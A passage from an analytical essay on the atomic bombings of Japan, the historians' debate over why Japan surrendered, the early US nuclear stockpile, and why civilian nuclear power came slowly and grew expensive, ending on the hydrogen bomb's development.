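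The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) estimated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons of incendiaries, 400 tons of high explosives and 500 tons of fragmentation bombs. Without the fragmentation bombs, which were included only to kill and injure people, about 160 B-29s carrying ten tons each could have done the same damage to buildings.

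The estimate for Nagasaki was 125 bombers. The Survey's report on the two cities gives slightly lower figures, 210 for Hiroshima and 120 for Nagasaki. Hills shielded much of Nagasaki, and by the report's estimate the same bomb would have done as much damage as 270 bombers over a large, flat city.

The estimate of 220 bombers looks reasonable. At the Tokyo rate, 83 bombers could have burned as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb destroyed, but Tokyo was exceptionally crowded and the wind was strong. At the average rate, it would have taken about 450. The Survey reported that the bomb multiplied the destructive power of a single bomber by 50 to 250, depending on the target.

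The value of needing only one bomber to get through depended on how many bombers a country had and how strong the defenses against them were. In August 1945 the United States had plenty of bombers, and Japan could do little to stop them. Using the new method of attack in March, the United States had lost only 22 aircraft in 1,595 flights over ten days. A country with few bombers, or one facing strong air defenses, would have gained much more.

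### The dead

Nobody knows exactly how many people the atomic bombs killed. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, traces most published figures to two sets of estimates:

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American military estimates, 1940s | 70,000 | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Japanese and international scientists, 1970s | 140,000 | 70,000 | 210,000 |

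The later estimate is higher mainly because it includes people missing from the official population records, such as Korean forced laborers and commuters. Stafford Warren, who led the Manhattan Project's casualty study, told Congress that his own figures were little more than a guess. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two sets of estimates, since the true number need not be in the middle.

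Blast, falling buildings and fire killed most of the victims. Others seemed to recover, then died of radiation sickness three or four weeks later. More than 90 percent of Hiroshima's about 200 doctors were killed or injured, and only three of its 45 civilian hospitals were usable. A German priest who saw the aid stations reported that at least a third of the people brought to them died there with almost no care.

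The March raid on Tokyo killed an estimated 80,000 to more than 100,000 people, possibly more than the Hiroshima bomb. But Tokyo was far larger. Wellerstein (2014) calculates in *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* that the raid killed at most 7 percent of the people in the districts it hit, while the Hiroshima bomb killed 26 to 46 percent of the whole city's population.

He also estimated that the Hiroshima bomb, if dropped on Tokyo, would have destroyed about 5 square miles, a third of the area the fire raid burned, and killed between 213,000 and 381,000 people, depending partly on where it fell. The estimate is rough because it uses a 1940 population map and assumes that people would have died at the same rates as in Hiroshima.

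Part of the difference came from surprise. People could hear hundreds of bombers coming and had hours to get away from a spreading fire. When a later raid burned 47 percent of Yokohama in less than an hour, fewer than 5,000 people died. In Hiroshima the authorities had given the all-clear 45 minutes before the explosion, and residents took little notice of small groups of planes. Nagasaki had tunnel shelters for about 30 percent of its people, but the alarm came too late and only about 400 were inside. Almost all of them survived, even in tunnels close to the explosion.

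The first atomic bombs were deadlier than bombs of the same power might later have been against a prepared city. The Survey believed that evacuation, shelters and better warning could cut civilian casualties to a twentieth, even in an atomic attack. That seems optimistic, because a single plane could deliver the bomb with a few minutes' notice.

### Japan's capacity to fight

The bombs did little direct damage to Japan's war effort. Trains were running through Hiroshima two days after the attack. The large factories on the edge of the city, which produced almost three-quarters of its industrial output, could have been back to normal within a month. Nagasaki's arms plant and steelworks suffered much more, but they were already short of raw materials. Across Japan, industrial output had already fallen to about 40 percent of its 1944 peak by July 1945, mostly because of the blockade and conventional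 bombing.

Nor could the United States have added much destruction with the bombs it expected to have. In mid-August an assistant to General Groves had promised about three a month. At the Survey's rate of 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs for each, that equals

3 × 2,100 = 6,300 tons a month

Allied aircraft had dropped 42,700 tons of bombs on Japan in July, and the air force planned to reach 115,000 tons a month. Three atomic bombs would have increased the July attack by about 15 percent and the planned monthly attack by about 5 percent.

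The effect on civilian morale was also limited. In the Survey's postwar interviews, 25 percent of people in the two bombed cities said the atomic bomb had made them certain of defeat, compared with only 6 percent in the cities farthest away. In Japan as a whole, military losses had been twice as important as the atomic bomb in convincing people of defeat, and other air raids more than three times as important.

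So if the bombs changed the course of the war, they did it by persuading the few people who could end it to do so.

### Why Japan surrendered

The decision lay with the emperor and the six men on the Supreme War Council. According to the Survey, the prime minister, foreign minister and navy minister were willing to accept the Potsdam terms. The army minister and the two chiefs of staff wanted to fight on unless the Allies made concessions. The council needed a consensus. Meanwhile, the government hoped that the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, would help it negotiate better terms than unconditional surrender.

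| Date in August 1945 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 7 | The cabinet sends investigators to Hiroshima; the foreign minister asks again for a Soviet answer on mediation |
| 8 | The emperor tells the foreign minister to end the war soon; in the evening, a scientist's report identifies the bomb as atomic |
| 9, before dawn | News of the Soviet declaration of war reaches Tokyo |
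| 9, morning | The Supreme War Council meets and remains divided; the United States bombs Nagasaki |
| 9–10, overnight | At an imperial conference, the emperor decides in favor of surrender |
| 14 | The emperor overrules the remaining opposition, and Japan accepts the Allied terms |

The Japanese historian Sadao Asada thinks the Hiroshima bomb was decisive in Japan's surrender. In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, an exchange of letters, he argues that it led the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, to propose at the 7 August cabinet meeting that Japan accept the Potsdam terms. The Soviet attack did not persuade the military leaders, who still wanted to continue the war on 9 and 10 August. They gave in only because the emperor told them to, and Asada believes the bomb had moved the emperor, a trained biologist who understood its power.

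The American historian Richard Frank also gives the bombs more weight than the Soviet attack. He told The Moscow Times (2010) that none of the alternatives guaranteed when the war would end, and that all of them would have cost more lives.

Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, responds to this argument by examining each meeting in turn. Togo's memoirs do not describe the cabinet meeting of 7 August as a turning point. Immediately after it, he sent an urgent telegram telling his ambassador in Moscow to get an answer on mediation, continuing the policy he had followed before Hiroshima.

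On 8 August the emperor told Togo not to miss the chance of "bargaining" for better terms. Asada adds "with the Allied powers" in brackets, but Hasegawa points out that Japan was then bargaining only with the Soviet Union. He thinks the Soviet attack mattered more than the bomb because it ended Japan's hope of bargaining. He does not call the attack a knockout blow either, and gives the emperor's decision as the immediate cause of the surrender.

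Hasegawa also stresses that the Supreme War Council did not meet until three days after Hiroshima, when the Soviet Union had already attacked. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems. According to a 1964 memoir by the cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, the prime minister ordered the meeting on the evening of 8 August, after hearing the scientist's report on the bomb, so that the council could discuss ending the war. News of the Soviet attack came several hours later. Hasegawa replies that the prime minister probably still hoped for Soviet mediation and, according to the prime minister's biography, made his final decision only after the invasion. Even so, the report on the bomb had already led him to schedule a discussion of ending the war for the next day.

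Ward Wilson, in *The Winning Weapon?* (2007), makes a simpler argument that the Soviet attack led Japan to surrender. Japan had two ways left to get better terms. It could ask the Soviet Union to mediate, or it could inflict such heavy losses on an invading army that the Americans would compromise. Both were still possible after Hiroshima, but in his view neither was after the Soviet Union invaded. The dates clearly support him on mediation, but less so on the plan to resist an invasion, because the army's leaders still favored that plan on 9 August, when they knew about the Soviet attack.

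The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 1993 that Japan surrendered because its leaders saw that they could no longer defend the home islands. In his view, the blockade and the loss of Japan's navy and air power had made this increasingly clear, and the Soviet attack confirmed it. He thought civilian suffering mattered little, whether it came from firebombs or atomic bombs. His argument explains well why surrender was close by the summer of 1945, but not as well why it came in the second week of August, because Japan had been just as vulnerable in July.

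The Survey went furthest in discounting the bombs. It concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by 31 December 1945, and probably by 1 November, without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan for an invasion. The historian Barton Bernstein objected in 1995 that the Survey's interviews with Japanese leaders did not justify such confidence. By the Survey's own account, the council remained divided exactly as before after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war within four days, so hunger and ordinary bombing might not have ended the deadlock by November. The Survey's main purpose was also to assess air power, and its conclusion gave ordinary bombing much of the credit.

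The surviving evidence may never settle the question. Asada notes that the Japanese government systematically destroyed its records in the weeks before the occupation, so historians depend heavily on memoirs and postwar testimony, some of it from witnesses who were protecting the emperor. The Nuclear Museum points out that the emperor's public broadcast mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet invasion, while his later message to the troops mentioned the invasion. He may have given each audience the reason it would find easiest to accept.

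Hasegawa's view has gained some support. *Why Japan Surrendered*, by Cook, quotes Richard Rhodes, who wrote a standard history of the bomb, crediting Hasegawa with changing his mind. But the dates fit a combination of the bomb and the Soviet attack better than either cause alone. The bomb made the emperor and prime minister more anxious to end the war, and the Soviet attack removed their reason to wait. The bomb also let the army accept defeat without blaming its soldiers, since no army without such a weapon could be expected to resist one.

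Even if the Survey was right about 1 November, the bombs may have shortened the war by up to 11 weeks. During those weeks, bombing would have grown heavier and hunger would have worsened in Japan, and fighting would have continued across much of Asia. In Hasegawa's view, the Soviet attack alone might have ended the war just as early, and the bombs' military value in 1945 was much smaller.

### The stockpile from 1945 to 1950

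After the surrender the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had very few. These are the Department of Energy's declassified figures. The last column multiplies the number of bombs by the Survey's 2,100 tons for Hiroshima:

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Total yield (kilotons) | Ordinary bombs needed for similar damage (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 4,200 |
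| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 19,000 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 27,000 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 105,000 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 357,000 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 628,000 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because many Soviet cities were larger and more solidly built than Hiroshima, and the bombs of 1948 and later were more powerful. Still, it suggests that the entire 1947 stockpile could have done less damage than the ordinary bombs dropped on Japan in July 1945. The 1948 stockpile was equivalent to about all the bombs American aircraft aimed at Japanese cities during the war, some 104,000 tons.

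NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* lists more warheads than the official figures, rising from 6 in 1945 to 369 in 1950. The official figures are more reliable because the government knew how many warheads it had, but both sets show the same steep rise after 1947.

In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The War Department's *Memorandum for Major General Lauris Norstad* (1945), written in reply, called these numbers high. The stockpile passed 123 bombs in 1949 and 466 in 1952.

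Production was slow partly because many scientists had left Los Alamos after the war, the Hanford reactors were wearing out, and technicians still built each bomb largely by hand. The first mass-produced model entered production only in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin.

The United States could not have used its bombs quickly. At the start of 1947 it probably had enough parts for only seven, and nobody had assembled any of them. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found from declassified records that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. The bomb was too big to load in the ordinary way, so the crew had to lower it into a pit, roll the plane over it and hoist it in. Through 1948 only about 30 B-29s could carry atomic bombs, and all of them belonged to the 509th, the group that had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

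Only a few people knew how weak this force was. As late as 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked publicly whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints part of his speech. Secrecy made planning harder for Americans, but it may also have led other governments to overestimate the threat.

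### What the monopoly obtained

The American monopoly lasted until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it is hard to find a concession that the United States clearly won through it. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and began to blockade West Berlin that June. It also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, under which the United States could have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

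The Berlin blockade was the most direct test. In July 1948 the United States sent B-29s to Britain, and newspapers took this as an atomic threat, but none of the planes could carry an atomic bomb. The blockade continued for another ten months. It ended after an airlift had supplied the city through the winter and a Western embargo had hurt the Soviet zone of Germany, so the bombers probably did little to end it.

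The best argument for the monopoly's value is that the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and it might not have risked this without the bomb. The monopoly may also have reassured Western European governments that were deciding whether to ally with the United States. But the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war and had good reasons to avoid another one, so it might not have attacked even if the United States had had no bomb.

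American leaders were also reluctant to use the weapon again, and their opponents could see this. A threat to destroy Moscow over access roads to Berlin would have been hard to believe even if the United States had had hundreds of bombs. By the time it had nearly that many, it no longer had a monopoly. The stockpile more than tripled in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

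## Why civilian nuclear power came slowly

Fission lowered a power station's fuel costs but raised its other costs, which made up most of the total. Utilities already had cheap electricity from coal, so they had little reason to buy a reactor unless it would save them money. In the mid-1960s many American utilities decided that reactors would save money and ordered them, but they stopped about ten years later as delays and construction costs grew.

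### The first power reactors

The wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford discharged their waste heat into the Columbia River. Their cooling water came out too cool to drive a turbine efficiently. A power reactor had to run much hotter and keep its fuel intact for months or years.

EBR-I, the Idaho reactor that first generated electricity, had an output of 100 kilowatts, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. That was about enough for the building it stood in. Later plants were much larger:

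| Plant | First electricity | Electrical output | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-I, Idaho | December 1951 | 0.1 MW | Research on reactors that make their own fuel |
| Obninsk, Soviet Union | June 1954 | 5 MW | Demonstration |
| Calder Hall, Britain | August 1956 | About 50 MW per reactor | Plutonium for weapons |
| Shippingport, Pennsylvania | December 1957 | 60 MW | Demonstration |
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | September 1969 | 515 MW (as ordered) | Electricity for sale |

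Only Oyster Creek had to compete with coal. Shippingport cost about $72 million, or $1,200 per kilowatt of capacity, and its electricity cost roughly ten times as much as coal power. Three years before the plant opened, Lewis Strauss had spoken of a day when electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb program.

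American companies could hardly have started much sooner. A 1946 law gave the government a monopoly on reactors and fissile material, and Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954. But the government was spending heavily on research in the meantime. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the Department of Energy, reports that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) accounted for about 20 percent of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10 percent by the early 1960s. Around 40 percent of the AEC's research spending went to power reactors, which was between 4 and 8 percent of all federal research spending, so a lack of money explains little of the delay.

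### What cheap fuel can save

Let f be fuel's share of the cost of electricity from coal. Let r be the factor by which nuclear fuel is cheaper for the same amount of electricity, and let a be the cost of everything except fuel at a nuclear station, divided by the same cost at a coal station. Then

cost of nuclear electricity / cost of coal electricity = (1 − f)a + f/r

Suppose that fuel makes up 40 percent of the cost of electricity from coal. The table gives the ratio for three values of a:

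| Non-fuel cost compared with coal (a) | Nuclear fuel is free | Nuclear fuel is 2.5 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.36 |

Even with free fuel, a nuclear station saves money only if its other costs are less than 1.67 times those of a coal station. Once fuel is fairly cheap, making it cheaper saves little. Raising r, the ratio of coal's fuel cost to nuclear's, from 10 to a million would lower the cost of nuclear electricity by only 4 percent of the price of coal power.

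In practice, nuclear fuel's heat advantage over coal was far less than a million-fold. A kilogram of uranium-235 can release about 3 million times as much heat as a kilogram of coal, but reactor fuel is mostly uranium-238, so a kilogram of modern fuel gives only about 140,000 times as much. Making that kilogram takes about nine kilograms of mined uranium, which reduces the advantage to about 15,000 times per kilogram mined.

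Uranium also costs far more per kilogram than coal. In the 1960s the AEC paid $8 a pound for uranium oxide, or about $21 per kilogram of uranium. American utilities paid around $6 a short ton for coal, or about two-thirds of a cent per kilogram. By weight, uranium cost about 3,200 times as much, so it was only about five times cheaper for the same heat. Utilities also had to pay for enrichment and making the fuel rods. If those steps doubled the cost of the fuel, r would have been about 2.5, the value in the last column.

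French accounts show how much fuel mattered to the cost of nuclear power. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) puts the whole program at 1,643 billion francs in 1998 prices, of which fuel took 431 billion, or 26 percent. Free fuel would therefore have cut the total by only about a quarter. These totals ignore when the money was spent. Counting interest raises construction's share, because the utility pays for construction years before it sells any electricity. *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) puts the capital share at about 80 percent on average.

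### Why a reactor costs more than a boiler

Most power reactors use ordinary water both to slow the neutrons and to carry away the heat. In a pressurized-water reactor, the water is kept at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid at around 300°C. It boils water in a second circuit, and the steam drives the turbine. The reactor needs a thick steel vessel to hold the pressure and thin metal tubes to separate the fuel from the water. The tubes must resist corrosion for years and absorb few neutrons. Zirconium does both, but before the US Navy's reactor program hardly anyone could produce large amounts of it at the necessary purity.

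A nuclear station needs safety equipment that a coal station does not. A coal fire goes out when operators stop feeding it, but a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the fragments of split nuclei continue to decay. At first this decay releases about 6 percent of the reactor's full heat output, or 180 megawatts in a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. That is enough to melt the fuel if the cooling fails, so the station needs spare pumps, emergency power and an airtight containment building of steel and concrete.

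### The submarine *Nautilus*

The US Navy had a good use for the pressurized-water reactor long before utilities did. The submarine *Nautilus* first went to sea under nuclear power on 17 January 1955, 12 years after Chicago Pile-1 and almost nine years before the Oyster Creek order. Other submarines used diesel engines, which need air, so they switched to batteries under water. The batteries lasted about an hour at full speed and a day or two at very low speed. In May 1955 *Nautilus* traveled about 1,300 miles to Puerto Rico in less than four days without surfacing. Its first load of fuel lasted two years and more than 60,000 miles.

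The navy wanted submarines that could stay under water, which diesel engines could not provide at any price. It was not trying to save money on fuel. Nuclear fuel's very high energy per kilogram also mattered, because a submarine has to carry its fuel. The navy commissioned its last diesel-powered combat submarine in 1959, less than five years after the first voyage of *Nautilus*.

A merchant ship gains much less from a reactor than a submarine does, because it has plenty of air and can refuel in port. The US government tried a pressurized-water reactor in the cargo and passenger ship *Savannah*, which entered service in 1962. The government took the ship out of service about ten years later because an oil-fired ship was cheaper to run.

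The submarines also influenced which reactors utilities bought. Shippingport used the type that Westinghouse was building for the navy, which was cooled with ordinary water, or "light water". In the early years of civilian power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Britain and France had chosen them partly because they could run on natural uranium. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which the United States could supply from its wartime plants.

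In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that this head start locked the industry into an inferior design. In his account, light water dominates largely because the navy adopted it early and developed it heavily, so rival designs came too late. Gillespie and colleagues instead credit the success of light-water reactors in the United States to performance, because they were the cheapest and most reliable in the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants. But by then the navy had already paid for years of work on light water, so those results do not show which design would have won with equal funding.

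Even if Cowan is right, a different choice might not have made nuclear power cheap. Britain stayed with gas cooling, and in 1965 it ordered Dungeness B, the first commercial plant in its second generation of gas-cooled reactors. The plant generated no electricity until 1983.

### Oyster Creek and the rush of orders

In the early 1960s, people in the American nuclear industry generally expected that nuclear power would not compete with coal until the 1970s. On 12 December 1963, the parent company of Jersey Central Power and Light announced that it would build the Oyster Creek nuclear plant (Gordon, 2023, *General Public Utilities Announces Plans for a Commercial Nuclear Reactor*). General Electric had agreed to supply the plant for $68 million, according to a 1964 article quoted in *GE BWR's Like Oyster Creek and Vermont Yankee Were Originally Designed For* (Atomic Insights). That was $132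 per kilowatt, about a ninth of Shippingport's cost per kilowatt.

Oyster Creek was cheaper per kilowatt partly because it was more than eight times as large, and partly because General Electric set a low price to win the business. The company called such contracts "turnkey". As Wise (2024) explains in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, the manufacturer took responsibility for the whole project, and the customer had only to turn the key. General Electric and Westinghouse lost a great deal of money on the 14 turnkey plants they sold.

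Utilities took the turnkey prices as a guide to what reactors cost, and soon ordered many more without fixed-price contracts. They also expected demand for electricity to grow rapidly. By the time the first full-scale plants were running, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of new capacity, equivalent to about 136 Oyster Creeks. In the 12 years after Oyster Creek, they ordered 222 gigawatts.

Only the expected value of civilian nuclear power had risen, though for a few years this looked like a jump in actual value. Utilities were buying dozens of plants before anyone knew what a full-scale one cost to build or run. The Oyster Creek plant began supplying electricity about two years late.

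The bomb program had also cost far more than early forecasts, but the American government paid because it wanted the weapon at almost any price. A utility whose nuclear plant cost only twice as much as planned could have bought cheaper electricity from a coal plant.

Few utilities had much chance to learn from their mistakes. About half of those that invested in reactors bought only one, and only a tenth managed construction or engineering themselves. Larger reactors were supposed to be cheaper per kilowatt, but they took longer to build. Gillespie and colleagues cite a government analysis in which the extra construction time more than cancelled the saving from size.

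The government also carried part of the risk through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. By one highly uncertain estimate, the protection it provided up to 2005 was worth at least as much as all the AEC's research on civilian reactors from 1954 to 1972.

### Did reactors become more expensive to build?

In the United States, the cost of building nuclear plants clearly rose. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, gives construction costs, excluding interest and adjusted for inflation, of about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for some of the plants under construction during the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that the last American plant cost seven times as much per megawatt as the first. Coal plants also became more expensive in the 1970s as utilities added pollution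 controls, but their costs rose far less than sevenfold.

*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) calculated the cost of electricity as it left 99 American nuclear plants. It found that recent cost forecasts for new reactors were well below the historical medians, and argued that such optimism needed more justification.

France had better conditions for bringing costs down. A single state-owned utility, EDF, built 58 pressurized-water reactors to a few standard designs, and about three-quarters of their capacity started up in the 1980s. Nuclear power eventually supplied almost 80 percent of the country's electricity. The program began before the 1973 oil crisis, but the crisis made it a national priority, and the government soon planned to order 13 gigawatts within two years. Nuclear power became more valuable there because oil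 became expensive, without much improvement in reactors.

Construction still slowed down with each new series, as Grubler's figures show:

| Series | Years of construction | Reactors | Capacity of each (MW) | Average time to build (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 1971–1979 | 6 | 900 | 63 |
| CP1 | 1974–1985 | 18 | 900 | 65 |
| CP2 | 1976–1987 | 10 | 900 | 67 |
| P4 | 1977–1986 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 |
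| P'4 | 1979–1993 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 |
| N4 | 1984–1999 | 4 | 1,500 | 126 |

Grubler estimated that the last French reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones. He had no costs for individual reactors, so he divided each year's construction spending among the reactors being built then. He blamed the increase on the move to larger reactors and on replacing a proven American design with a French one. He thought safety improvements played only a small part.

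The French state auditors published more detailed costs in 2012. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used them to calculate an increase of only about 1.5 times. Costs fell when EDF repeated a similar design, while larger reactors and those with better safety records cost more.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) widened the disagreement over nuclear construction costs with data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, costs rose much less steeply in several other countries than in the United States, and fell steadily in South Korea, where one company designed, built and ran the reactors. The study concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

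*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects mainly that the original study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. It also points out that South Korea was the only country in the study where costs clearly fell in the modern era, and that the Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit. The falling American costs of the 1950s and early 1960s came from small demonstration plants and turnkey contracts, so they were a poor guide to what a large reactor would cost after 1970.

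The reply also criticizes the French audit for leaving out €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs. Including them would raise the total from €73 billion to €83 billion, or 14 percent. This would greatly change the trend only if most of the omitted costs were for the later reactors. The real increase in France was therefore probably closer to 1.5 times than 3.5 times.

In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues found that more than 97 percent of the 180 reactors they studied went over their original budgets. The average overrun was 117 percent, compared with 71 percent for hydroelectric dams, 13 percent for coal, gas and similar plants, 8 percent for wind farms and 1 percent for solar plants. The median for reactors was 65 percent, because some projects with very large overruns raised the average. They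 also note that recent South Korean reactors, at around $2,000 per kilowatt, cost as much as the more expensive reactors that other countries started in the 1970s.

Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused rising costs with bad estimates. A plant can go far over budget and still cost no more than the one before it. They added that interest rates and loan terms differ so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in construction costs.

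This is a fair defense of using overnight costs to judge whether builders are improving. But a utility also has to pay interest, so the critics' measure is better for explaining why nuclear electricity did not become cheap. South Korea's experience suggests that rising costs are avoidable. It is weak evidence that reactors ever became cheap, because the figures come from the company that built them and costs were high at the start.

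### Delay, interest and labor

American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor often took 150 to 200 months. Delay adds interest even if labor and materials cost no more. Suppose that a utility spends $1 billion on a plant in equal yearly amounts and borrows at 10 percent. If construction takes 5 years, it owes $1.22 billion on completion. If construction takes 14 years, it owes $2 billion and has gone nine more years without selling electricity. In the American data of Lovering and colleagues, interest made up an average of 46 percent of the total paid before a reactor opened.

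Utilities had stopped buying reactors before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The last orders that led to completed plants were placed around 1975, and Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident. Many people blame the accident for the delays. New safety rules followed it and applied to plants already under construction, which explains part of the steep rise in their cost.

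In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) searched detailed construction accounts for the causes of cost overruns. Across 107 American plants, the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose as each of the four standard designs they examined was repeated, and for three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

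The estimated cost of one Westinghouse design rose between 1976 and 1987. Engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and other indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the increase, and the reactor hardware for much less. One reason, according to interviews with workers at American plants, was that skilled laborers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for tools and materials, working in overcrowded areas or dealing with clashing schedules.

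To estimate the effect of safety rules, the researchers examined the containment building more closely. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to inspections and other safety procedures on the site, another 30 percent to research and development, chiefly a new design with a much thicker steel shell, and the remaining 40 percent to declining performance in construction. These shares depend partly on the researchers' judgment, and the building was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost. Safety rules probably caused more than 30 percent of the increase, since they also influenced the new design and led to some of the rework that slowed construction.

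Utilities also needed fewer plants than they had expected. In 1973 a French government commission forecast that the country would use 750 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but France used only about 430 billion. The French utility EDF had built too many reactors and gone heavily into debt. American demand also grew more slowly after the oil crisis, just when long construction times made forecasting errors most dangerous. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote that no electric utility would seriously consider nuclear power.

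### Nuclear power since its peak

Worldwide, nuclear power grew quickly from the late 1960s to the 1980s, as countries finished the plants they had ordered:

| Year | Nuclear share of world electricity |
|---|---|
| 1960 | About 0.1% |
| 1970 | About 2% |
| 1980 | About 9% |
| 1996 | 17.5% |
| 2024 | 9.0% |
| 2025 | About 9% |

The figures for 1996 and 2024 come from the annual *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, as summarized in Brinkman's *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025 Nuclear energy worldwide in decline* (2025). The share has almost halved since its peak even though output is slightly higher. Reactors generated a record 2,702 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 (World Nuclear Association, *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*, 2026). That is about 1.5 percent more than the previous peak in 2006, which was 2,663 billion by the count in pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output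 irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). The world's total electricity supply grew by more than half over the same 19 years.

New construction is mostly in Asia and Russia. Four reactors started up in 2025, two in China and one each in Russia and India, while seven closed, according to RenewEconomy's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*. World capacity still rose by 1.6 gigawatts because the new reactors were larger than those that closed. Builders also began work on 11 reactors with a total capacity of 12 gigawatts.

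Reactors are still slow and expensive to build in Western countries. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had cost roughly $35 billion by the time the second entered service in 2024, compared with an initial estimate of $14 billion. Workers there and at an abandoned project in South Carolina installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. EDF began building a new type of reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy, in 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024. French state auditors wrote that the expected profitability of the next series EDF plans was still "unknown", according to pv magazine's *France’s top audit body questions feasibility of EDF’s nuclear plans* (2025).

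China, by contrast, has brought construction costs under control, according to Liu, He and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, recommends stronger regulation and domestic supply chains to countries that want to do the same. China also has growing demand for electricity and a state that can commit to a long series of plants, as France did in the 1970s.

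The rapid growth of data centers has given American reactors a new kind of customer. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could restart it. The owner had closed it in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. Restarting the reactor costs far less than building a new one, and its fuel is relatively cheap.

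## Which conditions made the three coincide

The jump in performance was so large because fission releases so much energy and there was no small working version. The United States could use the bomb three weeks after the test because it had prepared the factories and bombers beforehand. The bomb was so valuable as soon as it existed mostly because of the war. Four related technologies had only some of these advantages, and none produced a weapon or power source that was ready within a year of its first demonstration.

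Six conditions might matter, and each could be false in a given case:

- No useful device works below a certain size. This would be false if physicists could have started with a nuclear explosion as small as a grenade's and worked up.
- The smallest working device greatly outperforms whatever came before it. This would be false if the first atomic bomb had only matched a good chemical one.
- The improvement relieves the user's binding constraint, the factor that limits what the user can achieve. This would be false if the user was mainly short of something else.
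- The buyer hardly cares about the cost. This would be false if a doubled price would have ended the program.
- Production and delivery are ready before the first test.
- The buyer is fighting a war.

The American fission bomb clearly met five of these conditions. It only partly met the condition about the binding constraint, because the United States already had enough bombers to burn Japanese cities. In August 1945 the country lacked a way to make Japan's leaders surrender, and historians still disagree about how far the bomb provided one.

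### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which can release more energy per kilogram than fission. Los Alamos scientists had discussed the idea since 1942. Correll (2015) writes that President Truman first heard of the weapon in October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test. Truman approved its development on 31 January 1950, and the United States tested a device called Mike on 1 November 1952.

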